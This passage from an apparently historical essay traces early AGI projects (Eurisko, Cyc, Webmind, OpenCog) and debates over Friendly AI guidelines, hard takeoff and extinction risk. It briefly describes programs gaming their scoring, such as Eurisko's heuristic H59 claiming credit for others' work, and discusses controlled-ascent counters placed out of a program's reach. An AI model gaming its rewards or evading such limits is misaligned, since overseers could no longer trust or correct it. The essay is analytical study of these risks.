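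Almost all of this evidence comes from Lenat himself, who admitted that his explanation was partly circular because he had drawn his criteria for success from the same cases he was using them to explain. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, was kinder to Lenat and regarded his attempts to diagnose his own program as novel in a field that usually dropped projects after a few examples. At MIT, Haase wrote a new version of Eurisko called Cyrano, which progressed from operations on sets to the concept of number. He too observed that AM had not fulfilled its promise and that no automated super-mathematicians had followed.

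### Cyc and the recovered code

In the mid-1980s Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that software could reason with. He originally meant it to supply Eurisko with general knowledge, which fits his view of Eurisko's limits. He had found that Eurisko's lack of common sense helped it in the fleet game, where it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. But he believed that a machine without people's breadth of knowledge and sources of analogy would do best in fields that people had barely explored.

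Lenat worked on Cyc for most of the rest of his career, and it did not turn Eurisko or anything else into a self-improving general intelligence. A participant in the forum thread *Let's reimplement EURISKO* called his later work "an apparently massive dead-end project". In the 2014 argument over Wired's sentence, the member who thought 5 per cent too paranoid said that Cyc had far more computing power and decades of improvement behind it and still fell far short of a takeoff. These are forum members' opinions, not formal evaluations, and Cyc could have been useful for other purposes. But its history counts against the idea that Eurisko needed only a little more knowledge or computing power to succeed. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, a very different approach.

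Lenat kept Eurisko's code private, and some people were relieved. Another commenter in the reimplementation thread was glad nobody had published it, because it was a road to AGI but not to Friendly AI. Somebody else, who had tried to work through Lenat's papers, told the others they could stop worrying for now.

The code came to light after Lenat died in August 2023. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that it had been in an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, protected by a password while he was alive. A user then ran Eurisko "with almost no changes" on Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat had written it for. The recovered code may not be the most advanced version. A programmer who worked for Lenat on Cyc recalled that Lenat's later work at Xerox existed as a saved image of a computer's memory, and thought it had probably disappeared decades ago.

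The rerun is therefore a limited test, but Eurisko started on a modern computer and did not take off, as Lenat's analysis would suggest. The person who announced the discovery thought the code was valuable mainly to historians, and doubted that anyone would extend it without completely rebuilding it.

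## Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog: what Goertzel's projects could do

Yudkowsky judged Eurisko dangerous only years after Lenat had built it. Ben Goertzel's New York company, Webmind, was openly trying to build a thinking machine while the Institute was getting started. Goertzel planned for the machine to analyse and improve its own source code by December 2003. Webmind closed in April 2001, but he continued the work through two successors, Novamente and OpenCog. The Institute helped fund OpenCog in 2008.

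Goertzel had been a professor of mathematics, psychology and computer science, and had written four books about what he called the psynet model, a theory in which a mind consists of many simple agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, an essay written a week after Webmind closed, Goertzel (2001) admitted that the theory had mostly helped him rule out designs. He had tried for years to turn it into rigorous mathematics and failed. His first program based on it, in 1994, did little except use up the computer's memory.

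### A mind built from nodes and links

*Digital Intuition*, Goertzel's technical overview from the spring of 2001, describes Webmind's main program, the AI Engine, as a huge network of nodes and links. A node could represent a word, a concept, an action or a table of numbers, and a link represented a relationship. Links usually carried two numbers, one for the relationship's strength and one for the program's confidence in that figure. For example, after reading three stories in which bank shares fell when interest rates rose, the program might give the link between the two a high strength and a low confidence, and the confidence would rise after three hundred similar stories.

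The program used probabilistic inference to work out new links from old ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of stories about rate rises mention banks, and 80 per cent of stories that mention banks are bad news for investors. If the bank stories about rate rises are typical of bank stories in general, then at least 72 per cent of stories about rate rises are bad news, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Webmind had two versions of its reasoning module. One used a system that Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee, had developed over the previous decade, and the other was based more directly on probability theory.

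The program used evolutionary learning to come up with new ideas. It generated many small programs, kept the ones that did best, and combined or altered their parts to make the next generation. It could form concepts or learn procedures this way.

The program could not do all of this everywhere at once, so it also needed a rule for dividing its attention. Each node had a level of activation, which spread along links to its neighbours. Goals activated whatever had helped to achieve them before. When somebody typed a question, the program created a node for it and sent out small agents to link this node to others. It let activation spread for a while, then returned the most active relevant nodes as its answer.

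Goertzel expected each method to make up for the weaknesses of the others. A network with millions of nodes allows too many inferences to try them all, so loose associations would steer the reasoning towards promising ones. Evolution would supply new concepts, and reasoning would evaluate them. He thought the program's real intelligence would come from these interactions. Novamente and OpenCog kept the same basic combination. The idea was reasonable but hard to test with limited resources, because the interactions might not appear until all the parts were running together on a large scale.

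### What Webmind built

Goertzel and five co-founders began with a few months' money from the family of one co-founder, the former market analyst Lisa Pazer. A column in the Wall Street Journal then attracted private investors. Before the product's launch, the technology journalist John Rogers reported that the company claimed the product would help turn the internet into "an organized, collective mind of sorts". In 1999 a small venture capital firm invested, and so did Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at the bank UBS, who became chief executive. Intelligenesis, as the company was then called, announced that it had more than 50 staff. It later grew to 130, of whom 60 worked in Brazil. According to the Real AI Institute, a group of former employees who tried to continue the project, no more than 45 ever worked on the AI itself.

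Those 45 people spent much of their time rebuilding the program. In 1998 they found that a small set of agents was not enough, and divided the program into modules for reasoning, language and other abilities. By mid-1999 its core could not support the modules, so the Brazilian team rewrote it from scratch. The program also failed to learn language adequately from raw text, so the staff gave it grammatical databases made by linguists. They considered this a partial solution because they thought an intelligent program would have to adapt its rules through its own learning.

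The team therefore decided to teach it somewhat as people teach a child. "Baby Webmind" would live in a simple simulated world of computer files and directories, which it and its teachers could both manipulate. If somebody told it about moving to a new house, it would understand this by comparing the move to moving a file between directories. The team had not got this part working when the company closed.

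At the start of 2001 all the modules ran together for the first time, in version 0.5. This version had millions of nodes, billions of links and more than 750,000 lines of code, and it was hundreds of times too slow to teach seriously. It also had hundreds of adjustable settings that affected one another. Finding good values required many experiments, which the slowness made impractical, and the staff had to look for bugs at the same time. One engineer had just rewritten the most important parts in about 5,000 lines of a faster language. Goertzel hoped that this and other changes would make the program several orders of magnitude faster.

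The program's slowness was therefore an obstacle, and it also meant that the team had barely tested the main idea. Goertzel conceded that they had not been able to try all of the program's processes in realistic situations "or in interesting combinations". The team did not yet know whether a faster version would be intelligent.

The company's products worked better. Its Market Predictor looked for connections between news and financial market movements, and by April 2001 it was running a small hedge fund. Webmind said in its bankruptcy announcement that the system had made a healthy profit while markets were falling. Another product sorted documents into categories, for instance by whether messages about a company were optimistic or pessimistic. Goertzel claimed 98 per cent accuracy for it, against 40 to 60 per cent for competing products. These are the company's own claims, and it had a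 strong interest in impressing customers and investors.

Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence of progress towards AGI. With both products, the team found that a simpler program could do the job without the full AI Engine. The engine mainly contributed by exporting rules about which words and concepts were related. Goertzel compared this to a superintelligent thesaurus. If general intelligence had been emerging from the combination of modules, the combination should have begun to outperform its parts at something, but the company made its useful products by taking parts out.

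### The forecasts

Goertzel drew up a schedule for the rest of the work shortly before the company failed:

| Milestone | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Simple conversation in a formal language | Autumn 2001 |
| Simple conversation in English | February 2002 |
| Intelligent conversation (AI Engine 1.0) | Autumn 2002 |
| Proving theorems and improving its own code (AI Engine 2.0) | December 2003 |

He called these dates very rough, and elsewhere in the overview he allowed more time. He expected AI Engine 1.0 in one to three years and the self-improving AI Engine 2.0 one to three years after that, between 2003 and 2007. The bankruptcy announcement described a bolder company plan to finish a program with "true human-level intelligence" by the middle of 2002.

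Goertzel knew that AI researchers had made and broken such promises before, and he called his own "very gutsy claims". His confidence came partly from the design, which by 2000 he thought accounted for every aspect of the mind in the psychology textbooks, and partly from the amount of code the team had written. In the overview he wrote that they had "in theory" written 85 to 90 per cent of what real AI required, and in the April essay he called the machine three-quarters finished. But the amount of code was weak evidence of how close the program was to thinking, since nobody had yet seen it think. The remaining 10 or 15 per cent included making the program fast enough, getting knowledge into it, tuning it and teaching it, and any of these steps could have shown that the design was wrong.

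Goertzel blamed the closure mostly on a lack of money. An overseas media company pulled out of a multimillion-dollar investment after eight months of negotiation, and part of a replacement round then fell through. He later wished he had raised five years of funding at the start. If he had done so in early 1998, the money would have lasted until early 2003. On his own schedule, that was long enough to reach intelligent conversation but not self-improvement.

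More money would have given Goertzel a fairer test. But an observer in April 2001 had good reason to expect Webmind to miss its dates by a long way, since it had not learned English from text, could not yet be taught, and had needed two major redesigns in three years. Some of the staff were optimistic too. One employee, who found the AI Engine too complicated, went home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine by himself and said it would take three months. Another, who had the same complaint, thought his own would take years. Their estimates show how easily people in this circle could believe that a small team might succeed, as Yudkowsky feared, but neither man had built anything to support his estimate.

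### Was Webmind a careless project?

Goertzel told Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that Yudkowsky once gave a talk at Webmind "about how we should stop what we're doing". He also recalled that Yudkowsky was less worried about extinction then, because Yudkowsky thought he alone knew how to build a beneficial superintelligence. Goertzel was recalling events more than two decades earlier, but his account fits the Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI itself.

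Yudkowsky had reason to object. Goertzel intended AI Engine 2.0 to understand its own code and improve itself, which he thought could in theory lead to exponential growth in its intelligence, so it was in effect a seed AI. Its basic goal was to answer questions well, as measured by users' ratings or by how often they had to rephrase a question. This goal is sensible for a search engine, but in a superhuman program it has the same weakness as Eurisko's scoring system, which rewarded the heuristic H59 for claiming credit instead of doing useful work. The program might find ways to get good ratings without answering questions well.

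Goertzel also did not plan to keep the program isolated. He wrote in the April essay that if no investor appeared, his team might finish it in their spare time and release it on the internet "like a Napster with a mind", a reference to the file-sharing service. Webmind was therefore a careless project in the Institute's sense, although Goertzel hoped its success would benefit everyone.

As Webmind was closing, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had told the program that it was about to die. He may have been partly joking. Nobody could have meaningfully told it, because even Goertzel's optimistic schedule put simple conversation months away. But the question fits Yudkowsky's view of Eurisko. He thought that people who set out to build a mind should at least consider that they might have succeeded.

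### Novamente and the grant for OpenCog

Fewer than half of the 45 AI staff stayed with the project after the closure. Cognitive Bioscience's *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001) shows that by June, Goertzel was looking for investors in a company of about a dozen former Webmind employees. The company would use the technology to analyse data about genes and proteins. His next AGI company, Novamente, developed its software and designs between 2001 and 2007.

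By the end of that period Goertzel had returned to the idea of an artificial baby. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) reported from the Institute's Singularity Summit that Goertzel wanted to release self-improving AIs into Second Life, an online virtual world, as babies or pets that would learn from the people who played with them. This was a clever way to find thousands of unpaid teachers, and it gave the program a richer world than Baby Webmind's files and directories. Bailey wondered what would happen if such a baby became superintelligent with "the emotional and moral stability of a teenage boy".

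But Goertzel was describing a plan, and even a successful virtual pet would have been far from the kind of AGI people feared. A pet could learn to fetch a ball by watching its owner, and a small robot could learn to find its way around a room. To show general intelligence, the same program would have to apply what it learned to very different tasks, such as holding a conversation or repairing its own code.

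In 2008 the Institute and Novamente founded OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Timelines records that the Institute contributed a grant and Novamente donated a large body of code and designs. Google's Summer of Code programme paid for 11 interns to work on it that summer. According to Timelines, Goertzel had been the Institute's director of research since 2007. In his October 2010 essay on the "Scary Idea", which the think tank IEET republished, he linked this title to the OpenCog funding and said that he never directed any of the Institute's other research. He considered this arrangement "perfectly ordinary in a small start-up type organization".

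The partnership did not last long. Tyler Emerson, the executive director who had supported it, left in early 2009, and Michael Vassar took over. The Institute then decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus. After some delay, Goertzel gave up the title in 2010 but remained an adviser. He still credited the Institute with being instrumental in starting OpenCog.

### Why fund something you fear?

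In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote, "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die." He added that if he had not believed that, he would have gone to work for Goertzel at once. Three years later his organisation helped publish Novamente's code so that anyone could use and improve it.

One person who took the Institute's warnings seriously asked how it could persuade anyone to give up building AGI while Goertzel, its research director, was helping with a Chinese government-funded AI project at Xiamen University. Yudkowsky answered that he and Goertzel were "both convinced the other is mostly harmless". When someone asked whether he meant that Goertzel thought sensibly about the danger or was unlikely to succeed, Yudkowsky replied, "Wholly perceived impotence." He considered Hugo de Garis, who ran the Xiamen project, about a hundred times more harmless than Goertzel.

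This is consistent with what he had said in 2005. He could believe both that Novamente would almost certainly fail and that it would kill everyone if it succeeded. But that explains only why he tolerated the project. If success meant extinction, a grant did harm to the extent that it made success more likely. The grant was safe only if it barely changed the chance of AGI, in which case the Institute must have wanted something other than progress toward AGI from it.

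One possible benefit was credibility. A member of the Institute later complained that it had supported OpenCog and appointed "Professor Ben Goertzel" because critics had asked for software development and academic credentials, but that in each case "nothing changes". Another explanation is that the Institute was divided. Someone writing as a member later said that Goertzel had never received a salary from the Institute and had long opposed its ideas, and that funding him had been Emerson's idea. The mission statement adopted in 2007 lends some support to this explanation, because it included fostering a community of AGI researchers, which OpenCog could plausibly do. Leaders who wanted to build up the field would see OpenCog as progress, while a colleague who feared careless projects could tolerate it because he expected it to fail.

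Both explanations may be true, and both make the Institute look inconsistent. It had abandoned its own open-source plan in 2000 in favour of a private team. OpenCog then revived much of that plan, with volunteers and interns improving a shared AI architecture. But its leader, Goertzel, did not accept that AGI without a proven safe design would probably be fatal. Some readers of his blog were more worried than Yudkowsky. When Goertzel wrote about OpenCog in 2010, several told him they hoped the project would fail so that it would not kill everybody.

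### The record since 2010

Goertzel's own plans suggest that the work advanced slowly. In 2001 he was preparing to teach Baby Webmind, and by his schedule it would become a self-improving adult in less than three years. In 2007 he proposed virtual babies. In October 2010, after almost ten years and two changes of software, his list of early systems that somebody ought to build and study began with "artificial toddlers".

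The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020) introduced him as the founder of SingularityNET, the designer of OpenCog and the chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which created the humanoid robot Sophia. Sophia made Goertzel's work better known, but its humanlike face and fame are not evidence that it can think.

Shapira interviewed Goertzel after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and introduced him as the head of SingularityNET and the OpenCog Foundation. The current version of the software is called Hyperon. Goertzel still wants many separate computers to run AI together with no central owner, an idea he traces to the early days of the web. He now expects human-level AGI by 2029, and said he had agreed with this date when the inventor Ray Kurzweil published it in 2005. If so, the failure of Webmind had made him more cautious, because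 in 2001 he had expected to finish by 2004.

The 2029 forecast also differs in kind from his 2001 prediction. At Webmind he predicted what his own team would do with a design he considered complete. In the interview he relied mainly on the growth of computing power across the whole industry, and he acknowledged that AI had reached its present abilities in a pattern nobody foresaw. As an example of software that could soon be dangerous, he imagined connecting the next version of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to American weapons systems, and he did not mention Hyperon.

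Goertzel still puts human-level AGI in the future, so he evidently doesn't think Webmind, Novamente, OpenCog or Hyperon has reached it. Hyperon's progress is harder to judge than that of the earlier systems. Independent results on the tests used for other AI systems would be much better evidence than its designer's hopes. Webmind ran all its parts together, but too slowly to find out whether they added up to a mind, and Goertzel's plans of 2007 and 2010 were still for the infant stage. Yudkowsky's low opinion of these projects' chances was a better guide to the danger they posed than his warning about their reaching AGI.

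## Persuading AGI researchers to adopt safety measures

The Institute began trying to persuade other AI researchers within months of its founding. In October 2000 Brian Atkins told a mailing list that Marvin Minsky had attended Yudkowsky's talk on Friendly AI at a Foresight Institute gathering, and that Yudkowsky was trying to persuade Goertzel. Yudkowsky replied on 24 October that he had written Minsky off "unless something new pops up". Minsky had remarked that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, an open problem about prime numbers, might wipe people out to stop them interfering. Yudkowsky thought this was an elementary point and called it a subgoal stomping on a supergoal, meaning that a step towards a goal overrides something more important.

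Yudkowsky seems to have given up on Minsky too quickly. The next year Minsky used a very similar story, about the Riemann Hypothesis, to explain what an AI without safe goals might do. He could also have introduced Yudkowsky to more researchers than almost anyone else could. Around the same time, he was encouraging AI experts to take part in the Foresight Institute's work, according to a news item on its site.

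Goertzel looked more promising. He had read Yudkowsky's design paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and the two were trading comments on SL4. But Goertzel expected a Friendly AI to grow smarter slowly, within an economy still run by people. Yudkowsky hoped to convince him either that a very fast rise was more likely or that it made sense to "overdesign for that scenario".

The second aim was more realistic because it didn't require Goertzel to change his forecast. An engineer may design a bridge to withstand a flood she thinks will probably never come if the extra strength is cheap. Whether other AI projects would take similar precautions therefore depended on how much time and money the safety measures required.

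### The 2001 guidelines

By spring 2001 the Institute said it was "beginning to evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". On 18 April, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced a draft of what became *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky had planned a small addition to his design paper, but it grew to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the paper. It included a chapter on when Friendliness becomes necessary and another on evangelizing it. In *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, Yudkowsky invited academics and futurists to respond and claimed that the draft had moved the subject from pure speculation to "technical speculation".

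A much shorter document, the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, turned this theory into eight recommendations for people building AIs:

| Recommendation | What it asked of the programmer |
|---|---|
| Friendliness-topped goal system | Make Friendliness the only ultimate goal. The AI should pursue everything else, including self-improvement, because it helps people. |
| Cleanly causal goal system | Let each lesser goal matter only as long as the AI expects it to serve the goal above it. |
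| Probabilistic supergoal content | Have the AI treat its description of the ultimate goal as probably right, so that it accepts corrections. |
| Acquisition of Friendliness sources | Teach it the reasons behind the programmers' moral statements as well as the statements. |
| Causal validity semantics | Have it understand how it came to have its goals, and discard any that came from a mistake. |
| Injunctions | Give it some rules to follow even when it sees an argument for breaking them. |
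| Self-modelling of fallibility | Have it assume that it may contain errors it cannot see. |
| Controlled ascent | Make it pause if it starts improving very fast, so that the programmers can catch up. |

Suppose programmers tell an AI to protect patients but mistype the name of a drug. An ordinary program would follow the instruction as written. An AI built on these guidelines would treat the drug's name as a likely error, because it would know that its instructions came from fallible people who wanted the patients to live. Yudkowsky wanted safeguards of this kind and ruled out any that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because those would fail as it grew smarter.

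Controlled ascent took the least work to adopt. A programmer could add a counter of edits in an afternoon, though after Eurisko it was clear that the counter had to be somewhere the program couldn't change it. Simple injunctions also took little work if the program already had explicit rules, as did a clean hierarchy of goals if it already planned its actions. A programmer could easily list Friendliness as the top goal, but would then have to define it, which was hard.

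The other four recommendations required an AI that could understand reasons, intentions and mistakes, which no project had. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, an AI needed a tested ability to apply causal validity semantics once it had "any real general intelligence". It also had to be able to keep discovering more about Friendliness and improving its own design by the time a hard takeoff was even remotely possible. A developer in 2001 could therefore agree with every recommendation and reasonably postpone most of them.

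None of the AGI projects of the decade appears to have adopted the guidelines as a set, and the Institute could not show anyone how to do so. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, an email of 19 April that the journalist Declan McCullagh forwarded to his mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) admitted that the Institute had no code and was begging for the money to start writing some. He was annoyed that people got angry about this. But a busy programmer would have learned much more from a working demonstration, even in a toy program, than from 740 kilobytes of theory.

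### How people received them

When *Creating Friendly AI* came out, Eric Drexler joined Goertzel in praising it, saying it had begun to fill in a great blank spot in the picture of humanity's future. Wired had reported on the draft in April under the title "Making HAL Your Pal". Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told McCullagh for that article that making an AI friendly would be relatively easy compared with the rest of the problem.

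Halevy's reply was close to Yudkowsky's own view that Friendliness would take about a tenth of the effort, though it sounds dismissive. Yudkowsky gave the same figure in February 2002, with another tenth for self-improvement and the rest for general intelligence. The two men disagreed mainly about when to do this work. Waiting seems sensible if Friendliness is a small addition to a machine that nobody yet knows how to build, but Yudkowsky thought a takeoff might leave no time to add it afterwards. Neither man had evidence for the figure, since nobody had built a general intelligence or made one Friendly.

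Yudkowsky complained that the article had too much about him and nothing specific about his proposals. He wished it had mentioned that "Friendliness is not imposed" because it is what the AI wants, which might have made a cognitive scientist curious enough to read on. The complaint was fair, because he had no degree and no program and so depended on experts judging his ideas directly.

Hibbard made the most detailed criticism in May 2003. Besides wanting government regulation, he objected that the guidelines relied on undefined terms. Programmers were supposed to have the AI correct "mistaken" goals and seek "valid" and "good" ones, but the programmers or the AI would decide what these words meant. The full definition of Friendliness was no help at the start, because it required an AI to separate what all humans share from what varies between them and from individual personality, which only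 a superintelligence could do. In the meantime, a rich company could choose definitions that served its own interests.

Hibbard proposed something simpler in a message that Durant Schoon, a defender of the Institute, quoted in his reply. Programmers should make sure that the AI learned accurately and had the right values, and society should screen the AI's teachers as carefully as it screens people who control major weapons. This proposal has the same gap, since somebody must still define the right values. But Hibbard had found a weakness in the guidelines as a tool of persuasion. Programmers can test whether an AI stops after 50,000 changes, but they can't test whether it has found the valid source of its morality if "valid" has no definition. Even a willing project could not tell whether it had complied.

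Goertzel suggested that the argument depended on how fast the Singularity would develop, which he and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about in 2000. The Institute soon moved on from the guidelines, and in 2004 Yudkowsky proposed Collective Volition, in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. A project following the Institute's advice would therefore have had to change course after about three years. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, considered the proposal an improvement because it no longer relied on the undefined terms, though he thought it left his other objections unanswered.

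### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote his October 2010 essay on the "Scary Idea" to answer readers who had hoped OpenCog would fail. One had compared going ahead with a possibly unsafe AGI to committing the Holocaust. In the version that IEET republished, he defined the Scary Idea as the claim that advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely" to end the human race against its will. He agreed that AGI could do this in the worst case but denied that anyone had shown it to be probable.

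Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument, so he put one together himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably be unfriendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly end up with little respect for them.
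- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite. Defenders of the Institute replied that psychopaths can be intelligent without empathy, and that intelligent people feel very little for bacteria. These examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. But no builder picks a mind at random, and Goertzel planned to teach his AGI. The claim is alarming only if builders have so little control over an AGI's goals that they might as well be random. Eurisko's H59 shows that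 a program can acquire an aim its builder never intended, though Lenat noticed and fixed the problem.

Goertzel doubted that human values were fragile, because they have changed over the centuries, take many forms and still work. One defender of the fragility claim replied that he had misunderstood the difficulty, which is getting the values into a program in the first place. Goertzel's essay supports this reply, because he calls human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and says that people understand it mostly without being able to put it into words. The variety of human cultures is also weak evidence about machines, because people everywhere share much biology that an AGI would lack. An AGI that cared about people's health and safety but had never learned to value their freedom might lock everyone indoors.

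Goertzel had a stronger case about takeoff speed. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that point. Nobody on the Institute's side had data to contradict him, and the programs he knew best had improved slowly. Some of the Institute's defenders answered that even a small chance of extinction justified alarm. Others worried that this reasoning would justify almost any precaution against almost any story. The best answer to that worry was that the chance wasn't necessarily tiny, and that events with a 1 per cent probability happen fairly often.

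Goertzel had no strong view on what a hard takeoff would do to people. He thought it depended on features of the AGI that researchers would identify by experimenting with early systems. A defender replied that software nearly always has faults in its untested parts, and that nobody can test how a superhuman AGI treats people until one exists. This is the strongest reply to the essay because it doesn't depend on a theory of possible minds. It still needs one more step, since most faults, like the bugs that Eurisko wrote into its own code, just make a program work less well. To be dangerous, a fault has to damage the AGI's goals and leave its abilities intact.

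Goertzel's objections weaken the claim that extinction is "highly likely" much more than they weaken the case for caution. If there is a one in two chance of a hard takeoff, and a one in two chance that it goes fatally wrong, the chance of extinction by this route is 25 per cent. That is well short of highly likely, but no other industry would accept such a risk. Goertzel gave no figures, and his stated uncertainty is compatible with a risk that high.

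Goertzel's complaint that nobody had written the argument down also deserved a better answer than it got. One defender recommended a two-page conference paper from that year. Another was shocked that somebody as clever as Goertzel needed every detail spelled out. A third said that if nobody could link to a clear, well-organised argument, the Institute should make writing one a high priority. The Institute had been trying to persuade AGI developers for ten years, and its own former director of research should have been able to find the argument by then.

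### Could anyone prove an AGI safe?

Goertzel also doubted that a provably safe AGI was feasible. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions about physics, and physicists sometimes revise those. The proof would also need a precise goal, and nobody knew how to turn the everyday idea of safety into one. He suspected that any general intelligence running on affordable computers would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe but would need far too much computing power to build. Even so, he believed it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public.

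Some defenders conceded much of this. One thought a complete proof was out of reach, and would be so long that it was as likely to contain errors as the program itself. But he saw many options between a formal proof and hoping for the best, and thought researchers should get as close to proof as they could.

Proving that an AGI will keep its goals when it rewrites itself is different from proving that those goals are good for people. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, written while the Institute still had its old name, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) challenge researchers to build systems with human-friendly values that the systems "provably retain" as they improve themselves. A mathematician could make progress on retention without defining the values, for example by showing that no permitted change to the program alters its goals. Goertzel's point about fuzzy values,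 which Shane Legg had also raised in 2006, applies to the choice of goals. If somebody chose the wrong goals, a proof of retention would be worse than useless, because it would guarantee that the AGI kept them.

Goertzel wanted researchers to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. People would then decide together whether to go on to a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity.

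Most engineering becomes safe through testing early versions and fixing their faults. This would work well for AGI if it improved gradually and weak systems behaved much like strong ones. But an AGI with a toddler's abilities that shares its toys is too weak to gain much by taking them, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what a successor would do if no one could stop it from taking whatever it liked.

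The final step also conflicts with the rest of the essay. Goertzel says that humanity "is not going to voluntarily halt technological progress", whatever he or anyone else decides. If so, a pause is unrealistic, however bad the experimental results are. He also worries that "nasty people" might take an early system and hastily turn it into a superhuman AGI. At least one reader had always considered this worry part of the Scary Idea, and it closely resembles the Institute's fear of careless projects.

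Goertzel thought that avoiding AGI would also lead to deaths, because an advanced AGI could help cure disease. He framed this as a reply to the comment about the Holocaust, saying that anyone who held back beneficial AGI out of speculative fear was "killing my grandma". Each side was now accusing the other of killing people, which was unlikely to change anyone's mind. One defender of the Institute had warned that campaigning to ban an activity can make enemies of the people best placed to reduce its risks.

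### The 2012 dialogue

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Institute's executive director, tried a friendlier approach in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with the beliefs Muehlhauser thought he and Goertzel shared. These were that AGI was likely this century, would transform the world whether it arrived quickly or slowly, might wipe people out, and would take careful effort to turn out well.

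Although Muehlhauser and Goertzel agreed on much, Muehlhauser suspected a deeper disagreement about how to reason. He favoured what he called technical rationality, which combines logic, probability theory and decision theory with research on how people make mistakes. Goertzel answered that ordinary scientific reasoning had produced science and technology, while technical rationality had no such record. He argued that the theorems justifying probability theory assume, for instance, that every route to a conclusion gives the same estimate of its truth, which only a mind with unlimited computing power could ensure. Muehlhauser replied that the theory is an ideal, and that science works because it comes closer to that ideal than faith or tradition does.

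Muehlhauser and Goertzel each had a point about rationality, but neither point settles whether a careless AGI project is dangerous, since someone can distrust probability theory and still fear a hard takeoff. Goertzel also strongly suspected that precognition and other psychic phenomena were real, and he cited them as things present-day science might not fully grasp. That probably didn't make his doubts about rationality more persuasive to Muehlhauser.

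Goertzel gave Muehlhauser the example of an AI that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. The definition of intelligence Goertzel used in his practical work allowed a brilliant AI to have this goal. Yet he felt that the goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and he wanted a better definition that would explain why. Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by the standards of people who wanted something else. If Goertzel's feeling was right, a very intelligent AGI might drop a bad goal by itself, and careless projects would be much less dangerous. But Goertzel admitted that this was only an intuition, and a builder who relied on it would be risking everyone's lives on the assumption that the AI would share it.

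### Nine ways to improve the odds

A month later Goertzel and Joel Pitt, his colleague at Novamente, published the most constructive answer that any AGI developer of the period gave the Institute. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, argue that nobody can guarantee a Friendly AGI, but that builders can make one "significantly more likely than not". They propose that builders:

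1. give an AGI all the mental abilities that human ethics draws on;
2. teach it ethics through plenty of interaction, at a level suited to its development;
3. give it a stable hierarchy of goals;
4. keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved;
5. connect it tightly to the "Global Brain", the collective intelligence of people and their networks;
6. encourage people with different views to work towards a deep consensus;
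7. create a community of AGIs that support one another;
8. develop AGI software and the theory of its ethics together;
9. build advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

Goertzel and Pitt explain the first two through kinds of memory. A person deciding whether to keep a lost wallet may remember a similar occasion, imagine how the owner feels, reason from a principle, or do what she has always done. They wanted an AGI to be able to do all of these. In their planned experiments, human players would teach OpenCog's characters in a shared game world by praising or scolding them. The characters would also watch how the players treated one another, so the players would have to follow the rules they taught.

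Goertzel and Pitt recommend giving an AGI a few explicit top goals from which it derives the rest. They depart from the human model because people drop goals, hold conflicting ones, misjudge their own motives and often abuse great power. This is close to the Institute's 2001 advice, and their proposal for slow early self-improvement is close to its idea of a controlled ascent. But they also allow the AGI some spontaneous activity that serves no explicit goal, which they expect to alarm supporters of provable Friendliness.

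The paper also shows that little of this was in the software. OpenCog's characters had drives for energy, certainty and company. Goertzel and Pitt, who were still studying how the drives interacted, say that these were "not currently chosen specifically to promote friendliness". That was reasonable for a game character with no dangerous abilities. It also means that, eleven years after the guidelines, the AGI developer who knew the Institute best had not yet made friendliness his own program's top goal.

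### Openness as a safeguard

Goertzel and Pitt thought that open development was probably safer than secrecy, though they did not claim to have proved it. More people can find mistakes in published code, as Linux programmers had learned. A secret group can be taken over, attacked or betrayed by one of its members. Goertzel and Pitt also distrusted any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone. They admitted that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something terrible. But terrorists already had access to published knowledge about many dangerous technologies and made little use of it, apparently because they seldom had the skills to build working machines from it.

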